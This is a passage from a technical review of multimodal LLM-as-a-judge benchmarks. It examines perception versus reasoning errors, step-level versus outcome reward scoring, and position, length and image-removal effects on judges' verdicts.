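### Why the two error rates are not comparable

The researchers selected the existence, recognition and counting pairs because four small models got them wrong, but they did not select the reasoning pairs this way. Qwen2-VL 7B's error rate on recognition is 80.9% largely because they kept only pairs it had already failed. Its error rate on reasoning would probably have been well above the measured 48.9% if they had filtered those pairs the same way.

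The strongest judges better show how a judge performs when it is less like the filters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 31.8% of the 932 filtered pairs and 35.8% of the reasoning pairs, so it did slightly worse on reasoning even though the filter had made the other pairs harder. GPT-4o did worse on the filtered pairs (36.0%) than on the reasoning pairs (29.5%), but it helped label the reasoning pairs. Neither result looks like a general weakness in perception.

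The six judges had an average error rate of 41.8%, so they were right 58.2% of the time, only about 8 points better than guessing.

The two categories also overlap. Li and colleagues deliberately took the MathVerse questions from sections that depend heavily on the diagram, so a judge that picks the wrong proof because it misread an angle has made a perception error that counts here as a reasoning error. Conversely, a judge that counted the sinks correctly but still preferred the more detailed answer would add to the perception errors, because the tags describe the mistake in the answer, not the cause of the judge's verdict.

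*Multimodal RewardBench*, which did not use small models to select its pairs, suggests the opposite. Yasunaga and colleagues report that most of the judges they tested struggled with reasoning and safety. Their three best judges did far better on the short visual questions than on the mathematics pairs. This result doesn't settle the question either, since a short question with an obviously wrong alternative requires little visual skill. In both benchmarks, the apparent weakness depends on how the researchers made the pairs.

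### What model size improves

Comparing judges on the same pairs is safer than comparing one judge's results on different kinds of pair. Li and colleagues found that larger models make fewer mistakes and that perception improves most. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell 18.2 points, from 74.1% for the 7B model to 55.9% for the 72B model. The error rate on reasoning fell by an average of 6.0 points across the three model families.

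These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because the first comes from one family and the second is an average. Qwen2-VL's own gain on reasoning was 6.9 points, GPT-4o's over GPT-4o-mini was 12.3, and Molmo got 1.3 points worse. Counting has only 60 pairs, so the true gain there could plausibly be anything from a few points to more than 30. Qwen2-VL 7B, unlike the larger model, had also failed all of these pairs during filtering.

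The broader pattern has better support. On the hallucination pairs, the larger model scored 10.5 points higher than the smaller one in the Molmo family and 18.9 points higher in the Llama 3.2 family, and GPT-4o scored 33.1 points higher than GPT-4o-mini. None of these models served as a filter, and each gain was larger than the corresponding gain on reasoning. Larger models evidently avoid many of the visual mistakes that small models share, probably including counting mistakes. It is still unknown how much they would gain on pairs chosen without regard to small models' failures, because the filter lowers the score of any small model that resembles the four it used.

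### A different format changes the difficulty

The four small models failed these pairs when comparing answers, so a judge that scores answers one at a time may avoid some of the same mistakes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this on 1,247 of the 1,250 pairs by having each judge score both answers separately and taking the higher-scored answer as its choice. GPT-4o reached 79.9% with separate scoring, up from 65.8% with direct comparison, and Llama 3.2 11B reached 76.6%, up from 42.9%.

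A 34-point jump for a small model is hard to believe. Khanbayov and Kurban treat their figures as not comparable with published scores because the method differs. They don't explain how they handled ties, and counting ties as correct would raise the accuracy of a judge that gives many answers the same score. The scoring version of LLaVA-Critic reached only 52.9%. Even so, both results fit the idea that part of the difficulty comes from the side-by-side format rather than the images.

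### Planted errors instead of filtered pairs

Planting errors in good answers gives a cleaner test of perception. Pairs are kept whether or not a judge gets them wrong, so the selection doesn't make judges' perception look worse than it is.

Khan and colleagues tested judges on 1,253 written answers with planted errors, after human annotators had removed errors that were too obvious. Of these errors, 500 were in descriptions of what is visible. For example, the researchers changed a chef's knife to a cleaver, moved a book from under a table to the top of it, and added a statue to a park. The other errors concerned reasoning, the meaning of a scene or the content of longer texts. When the four judges scored answers one at a time, they most often missed errors in visible details and in the meaning of scenes.

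This partly supports Li and colleagues, and with much stronger judges. But 131 of the 500 changes in visible details made the answer vaguer or less complete rather than false. "A woman is in a vehicle" is still true if she is in a Tesla, and a judge that gives it the same score may have recognized the car correctly. Khan and colleagues also class a wrong number of dogs as a reasoning error, whereas on VL-RewardBench it would be a counting error and therefore a failure of perception. Reclassifying these two groups alone would change the comparison.

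In the most direct test of both kinds of error, Khanbayov and Kurban made two faulty copies of a correct chain of reasoning about an image. One contains a false visual claim, such as a wrong value for a bar in a chart. In the other, every visual claim is true but one step doesn't follow from the previous ones. A judge detects an error if it rates the correct version higher. The table shows how often eight judges did so on 100 questions about charts and 104 yes-or-no questions from HallusionBench, a test of illusions and hallucinations.

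| Judge | Charts: visual error | Charts: logical error | HallusionBench: visual error | HallusionBench: logical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 82% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 71% | 62% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 47% | 63% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63% | 63% | 54% | 66% |
| InternVL3 8B | 66% | 55% | 58% | 47% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 65% | 57% | 56% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 51% | 27% | 41% | 12% |
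| VisualPRM 8B | 69% | 58% | 89% | 83% |

In 12 of these 16 comparisons, the judge caught the visual error more often than the logical one. The newest judge in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also did so on charts, catching 72% of visual errors and 55% of logical ones. The main exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which missed nearly four fifths of the visual errors on charts but caught most of the logical ones. On HallusionBench, it caught both kinds about equally often. In their introduction, Khanbayov and Kurban repeat the claim that most judges' errors are perceptual, citing VL-RewardBench, but their own table gives it little support.

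The table doesn't prove the opposite claim, because some of the visual detections may be luck. With the image blanked out, the five open judges still rated the correct version higher in up to 51% of the chart cases and 60% of the HallusionBench cases. Equal scores count as misses, which is probably why GPT-4o's 13% on logical errors is so far below 50%. The planted errors also have no common measure of subtlety. A bar misread by half its height is easier to notice than one misread slightly, and logical errors vary just as much in how easy they are to notice.

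Researchers therefore can't say in general whether judges are worse at perception than at reasoning until they match the two kinds of error for difficulty, which they could do by planting errors that people catch equally often. For a developer choosing a judge, the differences between models and between tasks are already large enough to matter more than the general question.

### Misreading the image or ignoring it

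A judge that approves a false description may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and followed the text anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Using material from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, they altered a colour, a number or a position in a correct answer and left its reasoning intact. They had the judge evaluate both versions and also asked it the underlying question about the image directly.

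Qwen2.5-VL 7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases it also got the direct question wrong, which suggests that it had misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to penalize the false description. Flex-Judge 7B, a model trained as a judge, made the first kind of error in 9.4% of cases and the second in 14.1%. More than half of each judge's errors therefore can't be explained simply by misreading the image.

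The split is approximate. A model can guess the right answer to a direct question, or the question may not cover the altered detail. Park and colleagues also count it as an error when a judge gives both versions the same score, so some errors in the second group may come from a judge that detected the fault but treated it as too small to lower the score.

Park and colleagues also made copies with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The untrained judges rejected these more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual error was present. The researchers infer that judges rely on the text to recognize a bad answer. However, two errors are easier to catch than one of any kind, and without a version in which only the reasoning was faulty, the drop can't be attributed to perception.

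Stronger judges also sometimes mention errors in their written explanations that their scores do not reflect. Khan and colleagues found such cases with a Gemini judge, mainly when it scored answers singly, but counting these errors as detected improved the results only slightly. Most of the errors that its scores missed were absent from its explanations too. The judge may still have been able to see them, since Khan and colleagues did not ask it about each altered detail separately.

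One possible cause of error is that judges write their verdict last. According to *MJ1*, the model's attention to the image (the weight that its calculations give to the image input) declines as its output gets longer, so it is lowest at the verdict. A judge could then describe a picture correctly in its first sentence but base its verdict mostly on the two texts. If this is a common cause of error, the advice to improve perception first addresses only part of the problem.

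## Charts, mathematics and chains of reasoning

An answer to a chart or mathematics question can contain a visual mistake and still reach the right result. How a judge should score it depends on whether the task is to grade the result or the steps. Most tests so far check the result. On tests that check the steps, the same judges perform very differently depending on where the faulty steps come from.

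### A misread bar and a right answer

Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's sales over four months as 30, 45, 55 and 38 units, and a user asks how many months had sales above 40. A model reads the bars as 30, 45, 65 and 38, notes that two are above 40, and answers "two". The answer is right, although the model misread the third bar.

A judge that checks only the final answer would give this solution full marks, as would a program with an answer key. A judge that checks each step should mark the reading of the bars as wrong and the rest as correct. In training, a reward based on final answers would encourage this misreading, which would give 178 instead of 168 if a user asked for total sales.

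A reward model that evaluates the finished answer is an outcome reward model, and one that evaluates each step is a process reward model.

### What GPT-4V did with charts and mathematics

The chart and mathematics results in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al.) support the common claim that multimodal judges fail on charts, but only for some judges.

| Judge and format | Mathematics | Charts | All datasets |
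|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, scoring (correlation) | 0.606 | 0.645 | 0.490 |
| GPT-4V, pairs with ties | 56.4% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4V, pairs without ties | 80.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4V, ranking (distance, lower is better) | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro, scoring (correlation) | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.304 |
| Gemini Pro, pairs with ties | 43.6% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemini Pro, pairs without ties | 67.8% | 65.8% | 61.5% |
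| Gemini Pro, ranking (distance, lower is better) | 0.462 | 0.520 | 0.432 |

GPT-4V did better on charts than its average in all three formats: scoring, pair comparison and ranking. Gemini was near or above its average when it scored or compared chart answers, and poor only at ranking them. LLaVA-1.6 34B failed most clearly. With ties excluded, it agreed with people on 38.1% of chart pairs, compared with 64.8% of pairs overall. Charts are therefore hard for some judges in some formats, but they weren't a general weakness even in early 2024.

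These results don't show that GPT-4V read charts precisely. Some of the answers came from weak open models and may have been plainly wrong, which would make agreement easier. A judge can tell good chart answers from bad ones and still miss a single misread bar, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Khanbayov and Kurban's test.

Judges appear to do worse on mathematics, but only on some measures. When Chen and colleagues showed people GPT-4V's verdicts, the people accepted 61.8% of its comparisons of mathematics answers, the lowest rate of the ten datasets, and 79.6% of those on charts. They accepted only 47.5% of its mathematics rankings, even though those rankings were slightly closer than average to the ones people had made independently. This may be because people also read the judge's analysis, where a wrong calculation can lead them to reject a correct verdict.

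GPT-4V's accuracy on mathematics pairs also rises by 24 points when ties are left out, more than on any other dataset. Two solutions that are both right or both wrong naturally tie, but GPT-4V probably often picked a winner anyway.

### Expert-checked solutions and code

The mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench come from MathVista, a set of problems with diagrams and charts. The three best judges scored nearly the same on them, with Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly ahead at 68.9%.

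Yasunaga and colleagues dropped 40% of the right-answer solutions for flawed reasoning, which suggests that cases like the misread bar are not rare, at least for models from 2024. But the remaining pairs don't test whether a judge can catch such errors, because every rejected solution ends in a wrong answer. A judge could score 100% by solving each problem itself and ignoring the steps.

Claude had the best result on code, scoring 65.1% on 582 pairs. Of these, 282 ask for Python code that draws or repairs a chart, and come from a dataset with both correct and incorrect code. The other 300 ask for the LaTeX source of an equation, table or block of pseudocode shown in a screenshot. The chosen answer for these is the original source, and the rejected one is a model's attempt. To make sure the attempt was wrong, Yasunaga and colleagues compiled it, compared the resulting image with the screenshot,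 and kept the attempt only if the similarity was below 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

The judge sees the code but not the image it produces, so it has to work out what each version would draw. This is a different skill from reading a chart, and a developer could make it unnecessary by running the code and showing the judge the result. In the LaTeX pairs, judges might also be able to recognize the original source by its style, which may differ from anything a model writes, but their low scores suggest they made little use of this shortcut.

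### Marking every step

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps directly. The researchers started with 16,550 questions on mathematics, visual illusions and sets of several images, and kept the 6,715 that a small model, Qwen2-VL 7B, got wrong both with and without the image. QVQ-72B-preview, an open reasoning model, then wrote solutions. The researchers discarded those with wrong answers, had GPT-4o divide the rest into steps, and removed very short and very long ones. Three volunteers with PhDs checked and corrected what remained.

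This produced 1,000 correct chains of reasoning, from which the researchers made 12,634 questions in 12 tasks. In eight of the tasks, GPT-4o altered some steps, and the judge must return a string of digits with a 1 for each faulty step and a 0 for each sound one. The faults include wrong calculations, invented objects, wrong colours or sizes, confused positions and needless repetition.

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judge that approves every step is right about most of them. Ruan and colleagues use a weighted F1 score instead. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged steps are faulty) with recall (how many of the faulty steps the judge flags). They calculate it once for the faulty steps and once for the sound ones, then combine the two:

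score = (share of faulty steps) × F1(sound) + (share of sound steps) × F1(faulty)

The score gives more weight to the rarer kind of step, correct or faulty. In a chain of ten steps with two faulty ones, a judge that approves every step scores 18%, although it is right about eight of them. A judge that guesses at random on each step scores about 35%, and one that finds one of the two faults and raises one false alarm scores 57.5%.

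GPT-4o averaged 62.4% over the eight tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open Qwen2.5-VL 72B were within a percentage point of it. The open models below 10 billion parameters averaged 29.8%, which may be no better than random guessing. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also inserted the errors.

Longer chains were harder. On the task with general errors, GPT-4o's score fell from 77.8% for chains of up to ten steps to 68.6% for those with more than fifteen. Confident wording had less effect than Ruan and colleagues suggest. Adding words such as "definitely" to the faulty steps lowered the small models' scores by 6.8 points on average, but lowered those of the open models above 40 billion parameters by less than one point.

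The researchers also conclude that judges detect numerical errors well and spatial errors badly. The large open models averaged 51.3% on errors of detail, such as a wrong digit or symbol, and 23.4% on errors of position. But the spatial task has only 126 items, and its errors may be subtler. The score also depends on the share of steps that are faulty. Guessing by coin flip scores 35% when two steps in ten are faulty but 21% when only one is, so scores on tasks with different shares of faulty steps are not directly comparable.

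Two further tasks concern outcomes. In one, the judge sees only the first few steps and predicts whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o did this with 76.0% accuracy. In the other, the judge scores a sound chain and an altered one. GPT-4o gave the sound chain the higher score in 58.4% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82.2%. Equal scores count as errors, so Ruan and colleagues are wrong to treat 50% as chance level.

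### Whether step scores pick better answers

Scoring each step of a solution takes more work than scoring only the result, so it should be more useful. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ViLBench* with Best-of-N sampling. GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each question, seven vision-language models scored every step from 1 to 5, and the solution with the best score became the answer. They compared choosing a solution by its last step's score alone, as an outcome reward model would, with choosing by the scores of all its steps.

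The choice between using the last step alone and averaging all the steps made little difference. The last step alone did better on four of five benchmarks, by an average of 0.3 points. Averaging all the steps did better by 1.7 points on the fifth, which consists of questions about everyday photographs. Averaging the last two steps was slightly better than either, by about half a point. Averaging in every step may not help more because some steps restate the question or describe an irrelevant part of the picture, which is weak evidence of whether the solution is right.

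Tu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 600 questions on which step scores should matter. They used six open models as judges and selected questions on which using the scores of all the steps had led to better choices than using only the last score. Without help, GPT-4o answers only 27.3% of these questions correctly. With three of the open models as judges, using all the step scores raised its accuracy from 28.1% to 31.1%.

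Part of that gain comes from how the researchers selected the questions, which they chose because step scores helped these same judges choose among GPT-4o's solutions. When other models wrote the solutions, the gain was 0.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and zero for OpenAI's o1. Although ViLBench's questions are hard, it is weak evidence that scoring every step is worth the effort.

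### One planted error in a sound solution

The misread bar has its closest match in M-JudgeBench, which Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. Of its 3,712 pairs, 738 test whether a judge notices a faulty step when the final answer is right. (Most of the others compare right and wrong solutions of similar or very different lengths.)

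For these 738 pairs, the researchers took fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly. They then had a model add one kind of error to a solution without changing its final answer. The error is a visual mistake, a logical flaw or a slip such as a misspelling or two swapped digits. The original solution is the chosen answer. The last column of the table comes from a different task, in which one model wrote two short solutions to the same question, one right and one wrong.

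| Judge | Visual error | Logical error | Slip | Right or wrong solution, same author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 53.6% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 46.3% |

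Strong judges find nearly all the planted visual and logical errors, while two older small models perform close to chance. The same strong judges are much worse at telling a right solution from a wrong one, although that sounds like the easier task.

The way the pairs are made probably explains most of this. The two solutions in a planted-error pair are nearly identical, so the judge can immediately find the difference and only has to decide which version of one passage is better, whereas separately written solutions may differ in every sentence.

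Some planted errors can also be found without the image. In one example, the image is a family tree marking who has an inherited disease, and the altered solution calls an affected daughter a son. The unchanged text still relies on her being female, so the solution contradicts itself. In an example of a logical flaw, the altered text says that chloroplasts have three membranes, which is a factual mistake about biology, not a faulty inference. Scores above 90% therefore show that judges notice a discrepancy between two texts, but are weaker evidence that they check each step against the image.

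### Flaws that models make on their own

Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses naturally occurring errors. Its reasoning task has 1,000 pairs of solutions, mostly about spatial puzzles, small details and comparisons between several images. For each solution with the right answer, Hu and colleagues asked three people whether the reasoning was sound. The chosen solution in each pair has the right answer and reasoning that all three considered free of major errors. The rejected solution has either a wrong answer or the right answer with reasoning in which all three found major errors.

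GPT-4o scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 scored 70.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 79.5%. The best open judge, Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, scored 57.3%.

Some solutions include images that the model drew or edited while working on the problem. The breakdown below covers only pairs in which both solutions contain such images or neither does. It excludes pairs in which only one does, because judges' preference for answers with images heavily affects those results.

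| Judge | Text only: faulty reasoning | Text only: wrong answer | With images: faulty reasoning | With images: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 56.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.7% | 56.9% | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0% | 65.6% | 73.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 80.3% | 69.6% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5% | 82.5% | 71.9% | 84.8% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at rejecting wrong answers than right answers with faulty reasoning, by 13 points on solutions with images and 7 on those without. A judge that can solve the puzzle can reject a wrong answer by checking only the last line, so the most likely reason the other judges didn't do clearly better on wrong answers is that they couldn't solve many of the puzzles themselves. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since each figure for faulty reasoning is based on fewer than 120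 pairs.

GPT-4o noticed 97% of the logical errors planted in M-JudgeBench but did little better than guessing on faulty reasoning that models had produced on their own. The questions also differ, since M-JudgeBench uses solutions to easy problems. Still, a developer who wants a judge to filter real solutions should give more weight to the second result, because real solutions don't come with a corrected copy for comparison.

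### Marking a problem the judge cannot solve

A judge can find a mistake in a solution it couldn't have written if the mistake is visible in the text, as with the contradictory family tree. Other mistakes can't be found without knowing the subject. In another example from M-JudgeBench, a table lists a country's wages, profits, taxes and subsidies, and the question asks for its gross domestic product at market prices. One solution gives 863,000 and the other 784,000. Both copy and add the numbers correctly, but the second leaves out taxes on products, less subsidies. To notice the omission, a judge has to know that market prices include these taxes, just as someone answering the question would.

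*S2J*, a 2025 study of generative reward models, measured both abilities. *S2J* (2025) reports that models with similar problem-solving ability judge about equally well, and that better solvers are better judges. It also finds that models often misjudge problems they can solve. Overall accuracy on pairs therefore has two parts:

accuracy = P(solves) × P(judges correctly | solves) + P(fails) × P(judges correctly | fails)

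A model that solves 60% of the problems and guesses on the rest can judge at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% correctly. If it also misjudges a fifth of the problems it can solve, its accuracy drops to 68%. More skill at mathematics would raise the 80% limit but would not by itself stop the model from misjudging problems it can solve.

That loss occurs with images too. In one case from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a model that was asked directly for a name correctly replied that it couldn't be determined from the picture. When the same model judged answers to that question, the more informative answer misled it. Park and colleagues' judges likewise answered the underlying question correctly but then failed to penalize false descriptions.

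The evidence is mixed on whether better solvers are also better judges of images. Chen, Yao and colleagues report a strong link on M-JudgeBench, where the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B beat several similarly sized models trained specifically as judges. Tu and colleagues found a link when models scored only the last step but almost none when they scored every step. GPT-4o was the best solver in that comparison but a poor judge, possibly because it rated too many solutions highly. With only seven models, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a weak correlation can't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

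QVQ-72B-preview is the most extreme case of a model that solves problems well but judges solutions poorly. It wrote the correct solutions used to build VLRMBench, yet scored only 34.3% on finding altered steps in them. According to Ruan and colleagues, it often answered the original question instead of marking the steps as instructed. Its low score therefore reflects a failure to follow instructions at least as much as an inability to find errors.

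*Judging the Judges* (2025) tests judges on charts both with and without a reference answer, which is one way to separate the ability to read a chart from the ability to assess a response. With the reference, the judge can compare two texts instead of having to read the chart. Providing a reference helps in evaluation, where answer keys exist, but isn't possible when a user asks about a new chart.

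Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help correct a stronger one. Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered mathematics problems, the 7B version commented on its reasoning, and the 72B model tried again. It corrected 6.4% of its wrong answers after the 7B model's comments and 10.8% after its own. When the 72B model commented on the 7B model's reasoning, the 7B model corrected 21.0% of its wrong answers. A second attempt without any comments might have fixed as many as the 6.4%, so this result doesn't establish that a model can usefully critique work beyond its own ability. The correction rate also leaves out any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones after a mistaken comment.

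## What should and should not change a verdict: order, length and the image

A judge can pick the right answer merely because it comes first or is longer. To test for this, researchers change one feature of a test item and check whether the verdict changes.

A judge's verdict should stay the same when someone swaps the two answers or pads one with words that add nothing. It should change when the visual evidence changes, because an answer that is true of one photograph may be false of another. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 never changes its verdict, while one that scores at random will give different scores for almost any new image.

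### Four ways of handling order

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and benchmarks handle this in different ways. Multimodal RewardBench shows each pair once, in a random order. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues show each pair five times, in a random order each time, and take the majority verdict. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count each verdict separately. The strictest option gives credit only if the judge is right in both orders.

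Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 60% of pairs regardless of order, and picks the first answer in the rest. If each pair is shown once in a random order, the better answer comes first half the time, so the judge scores 60 + 40/2 = 80%. Taking the majority verdict over five random orders still gives 80%, because the better answer is equally likely to come first or second in most of them. Counting both orders separately also gives 80%, since the judge gets one of the two verdicts right on each pair in the other 40%. Under the strict rule, which requires the right verdict in both orders, the judge scores 60%.

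| Protocol | Picks the first answer when unsure | Flips a coin when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 80% | 80% |
| Majority over five random orders | 80% | 80% |
| Both orders, counted separately | 80% | 80% |
| Credit only if right in both orders | 60% | 70% |

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias from helping or hurting a judge on average, but it also hides the bias. Hu and colleagues write that counting both orders penalizes judges with strong position bias, although their method penalizes these judges no more than judges that guess. But if a developer always puts a new model's answer first, the judge in the example will overrate the new model, while a judge that guesses at random won't.

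A benchmark could report both the judge's average accuracy over the two orders and its strict score, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Twice the difference between them is the share of pairs on which the judge is right in only one order. With an average of 80% and a strict score of 60%, that share is 2 × (80 − 60) = 40%.

The lenient protocols also differ in how much their scores depend on chance. On 1,250 pairs, each shown in one random order, the judge in the example would usually score between 78% and 82%. Counting both orders always gives exactly 80%. Majority voting can raise a judge's score when position influences the verdict but doesn't determine it. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second will be right on 65% of single votes, but on 76% of five-vote majorities.

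### Measured effects of order

Zhang and colleagues' scoring is close to the strict rule, because they count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which is wrong whenever people saw a winner. Only 51.5% of GPT-4V's verdicts on generated images stayed the same when the order was swapped, compared with 92% on captions. The researchers still report minimal position bias, because neither position had a clear advantage. GPT-4V favoured the first image in 10.1% of pairs and the second in 9.1%. In the remaining 29%, it probably chose a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. Some of its image verdicts might have changed even if the researchers had simply repeated the same prompt. The sample size is also uncertain, because these percentages don't fit the 70 pairs that the paper lists, though they do fit 99.

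Chen and colleagues found that when the prompt contained an example sequence such as "ABCD", LLaVA gave that same order in 88.2% of its rankings. Choosing at random among the 24 possible orders would produce it about 4% of the time. If the correct orders are random, always answering ABCD is no more accurate than ranking at random, so this copying could explain much of LLaVA's poor ranking result. Putting several examples in the prompt reduced it.

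Scores can also depend on position if the judge sees both answers in one prompt. Ruan and colleagues had models score two chains of reasoning, with the better one first in one run and second in another. Three of the models adjusted their scores to the quality of the reasoning, but the researchers also found position bias. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

Newer judges still differ widely in how reliably they keep their preferences when the answers are swapped. Lee, Park and Im (2026) found this in *MM-JudgeBias*, where they tested five recent judges on 200 pairs.

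### Padding an answer

Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V and Gemini gave higher scores to longer answers. The longer answers may have been better, so to test for bias, the researchers had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their meaning and had both judges score the results. GPT-4V's scores rose by an average of 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.75, on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 couldn't see the images, so it could hardly have added correct visual details. But it may have made some answers clearer or added useful background, which would justify part of the increase. Human grades for both versions would show how much.

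Lee and colleagues padded answers by hand with filler sentences that left the content unchanged. They showed judges the original and padded versions in both orders and measured how often each judge preferred the original. They conclude that judges are even more vulnerable to padding than to order, and that some strongly favour the padded version.

The two tests have different baselines, however. A judge that ignores order scores 100% on the order test, but a judge that ignores filler scores about 50% on the padding test, because it has no basis for choosing between the two versions. Only a score well below 50% shows a preference for padding.

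The author of an answer shouldn't affect the verdict either. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while Gemini did not. Lee and colleagues report the same tendency in newer judges. A judge's own answers may also be better, so the fairest test is to compare the scores it gives them with the scores other judges give them.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

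Extra length deserves credit when it gives users something they asked for or need. If the question is how many cups are on a café table, "two" is a complete answer, and adding that one is chipped doesn't improve it. If a blind user asks for a description of the table, the chipped cup is worth mentioning, as long as the detail is accurate. In a mathematics problem, showing the working deserves credit because it lets the reader check the result.

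A judge should therefore neither reward nor penalize length by a fixed amount. It should check whether the user would lose anything useful if the extra sentences were deleted. In the traffic-light item from Multimodal RewardBench, the user would, because only the longer answer gives all three directions. But each additional claim about an image also adds a risk of error.

### Matching and balancing lengths

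Benchmark makers can match the lengths of the two answers in each pair or balance lengths across the whole set. Li and colleagues did both, keeping the difference below 10% on the reasoning pairs. Length is almost useless as a clue in those pairs, but researchers also can't use them to test whether a judge has a length bias.

Across VL-RewardBench as a whole, the differences in word count between the chosen and rejected answers centre on zero, so always picking the longer answer should score about 50%. A judge that can identify the better answer in 60% of the pairs, and picks the longer one in the rest, would score 80%. If the longer answer were better in 70% of the pairs, the same judge would score 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%. Balancing the lengths removes those 8 extra points but not the judge's bias, and the three categories could have imbalances that cancel out overall.

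### Long and short answers in M-JudgeBench

M-JudgeBench measures length bias directly, using pairs of solutions with very different lengths. In one task only the short solution is correct, and in another only the long one is. The reported percentages imply 325 pairs for each of these tasks. A third task, with 960 pairs, compares a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: C", with a full chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

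| Judge | Short solution right | Long solution right | Picks the long solution | Bare answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 57% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 47.4% | 72.0% | 62% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 73% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 46% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 32% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 52.5% | 45.5% | 47% | 35.5% |

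The fourth column combines the two before it and shows how often a judge picks the long solution, whether or not that solution is right. An unbiased judge would pick it about half the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have nearly the same accuracy over these 650 pairs, about 56.5%, but GPT-4.1 picks the long solution 73% of the time and GPT-4o only 46%. Qwen3-VL 4B is clearly biased toward short solutions. The common claim that judges favor longer answers is therefore true of only some judges.

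The results look much worse for answers given without reasoning. Chen, Yao and colleagues conclude that judges consistently prefer a flawed chain of reasoning to a short correct answer. However, they used only questions that all of their answering models had got wrong. A judge of similar ability will probably get these questions wrong too, and may choose the flawed solution because it matches the judge's own answer. GPT-4.1 was itself one of the answering models.

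LLaVA-1.6 7B has the highest score on this task even though it is one of the weakest judges on the rest of the benchmark, which fits that explanation. It is closer to guessing, so it shares fewer of the strong models' errors. The prompts also told general-purpose judges to give their verdict without writing out their reasoning. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers could cut the wrong solution down to its final answer and test the same judges again.

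### Judging without the image

The simplest way to test whether a verdict depends on the image is to remove it. Chen and colleagues did this with about a tenth of the material in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. On pairs without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people 86.8% of the time with no image and 87.8% with a written description instead. With the image, it agreed with people 77.3% of the time on the full set of pairs.

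The three figures cover different pairs, so they don't show that the image made GPT-4V a worse judge. The sample had 425 pairs, but GPT-4V returned only 355 verdicts without the image. Ties make a larger difference. When they count, GPT-4V's agreement without the image is 49.1%. Correct choices of a winner therefore can't exceed 49.1% of all pairs, so the tie-free set, where agreement is 86.8%, can contain at most 49.1/86.8, or about 57%, of them. The same calculation gives limits of 62% with the description and 82% with the image. GPT-4V apparently called many more ties when it couldn't see the image, and the pairs on which it still chose a winner were probably easy to judge without it, for example because one answer contradicts itself or ignores the question.

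Scoring single answers depended more on visual information. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores was 0.299 without the image, 0.435 with the description, and 0.490 with the image, though the last figure is from the full set.

### Do descriptions help text-only judges?

The same experiment included three language models that can't process images. Chen and colleagues write that descriptions greatly improved these models' judgements, to a correlation of 0.435 in scoring, but their table contradicts this.

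| Judge | Scoring: no image | Scoring: description | Pairs without ties: no image | Pairs without ties: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (text only) | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (text only) | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 59.1% |
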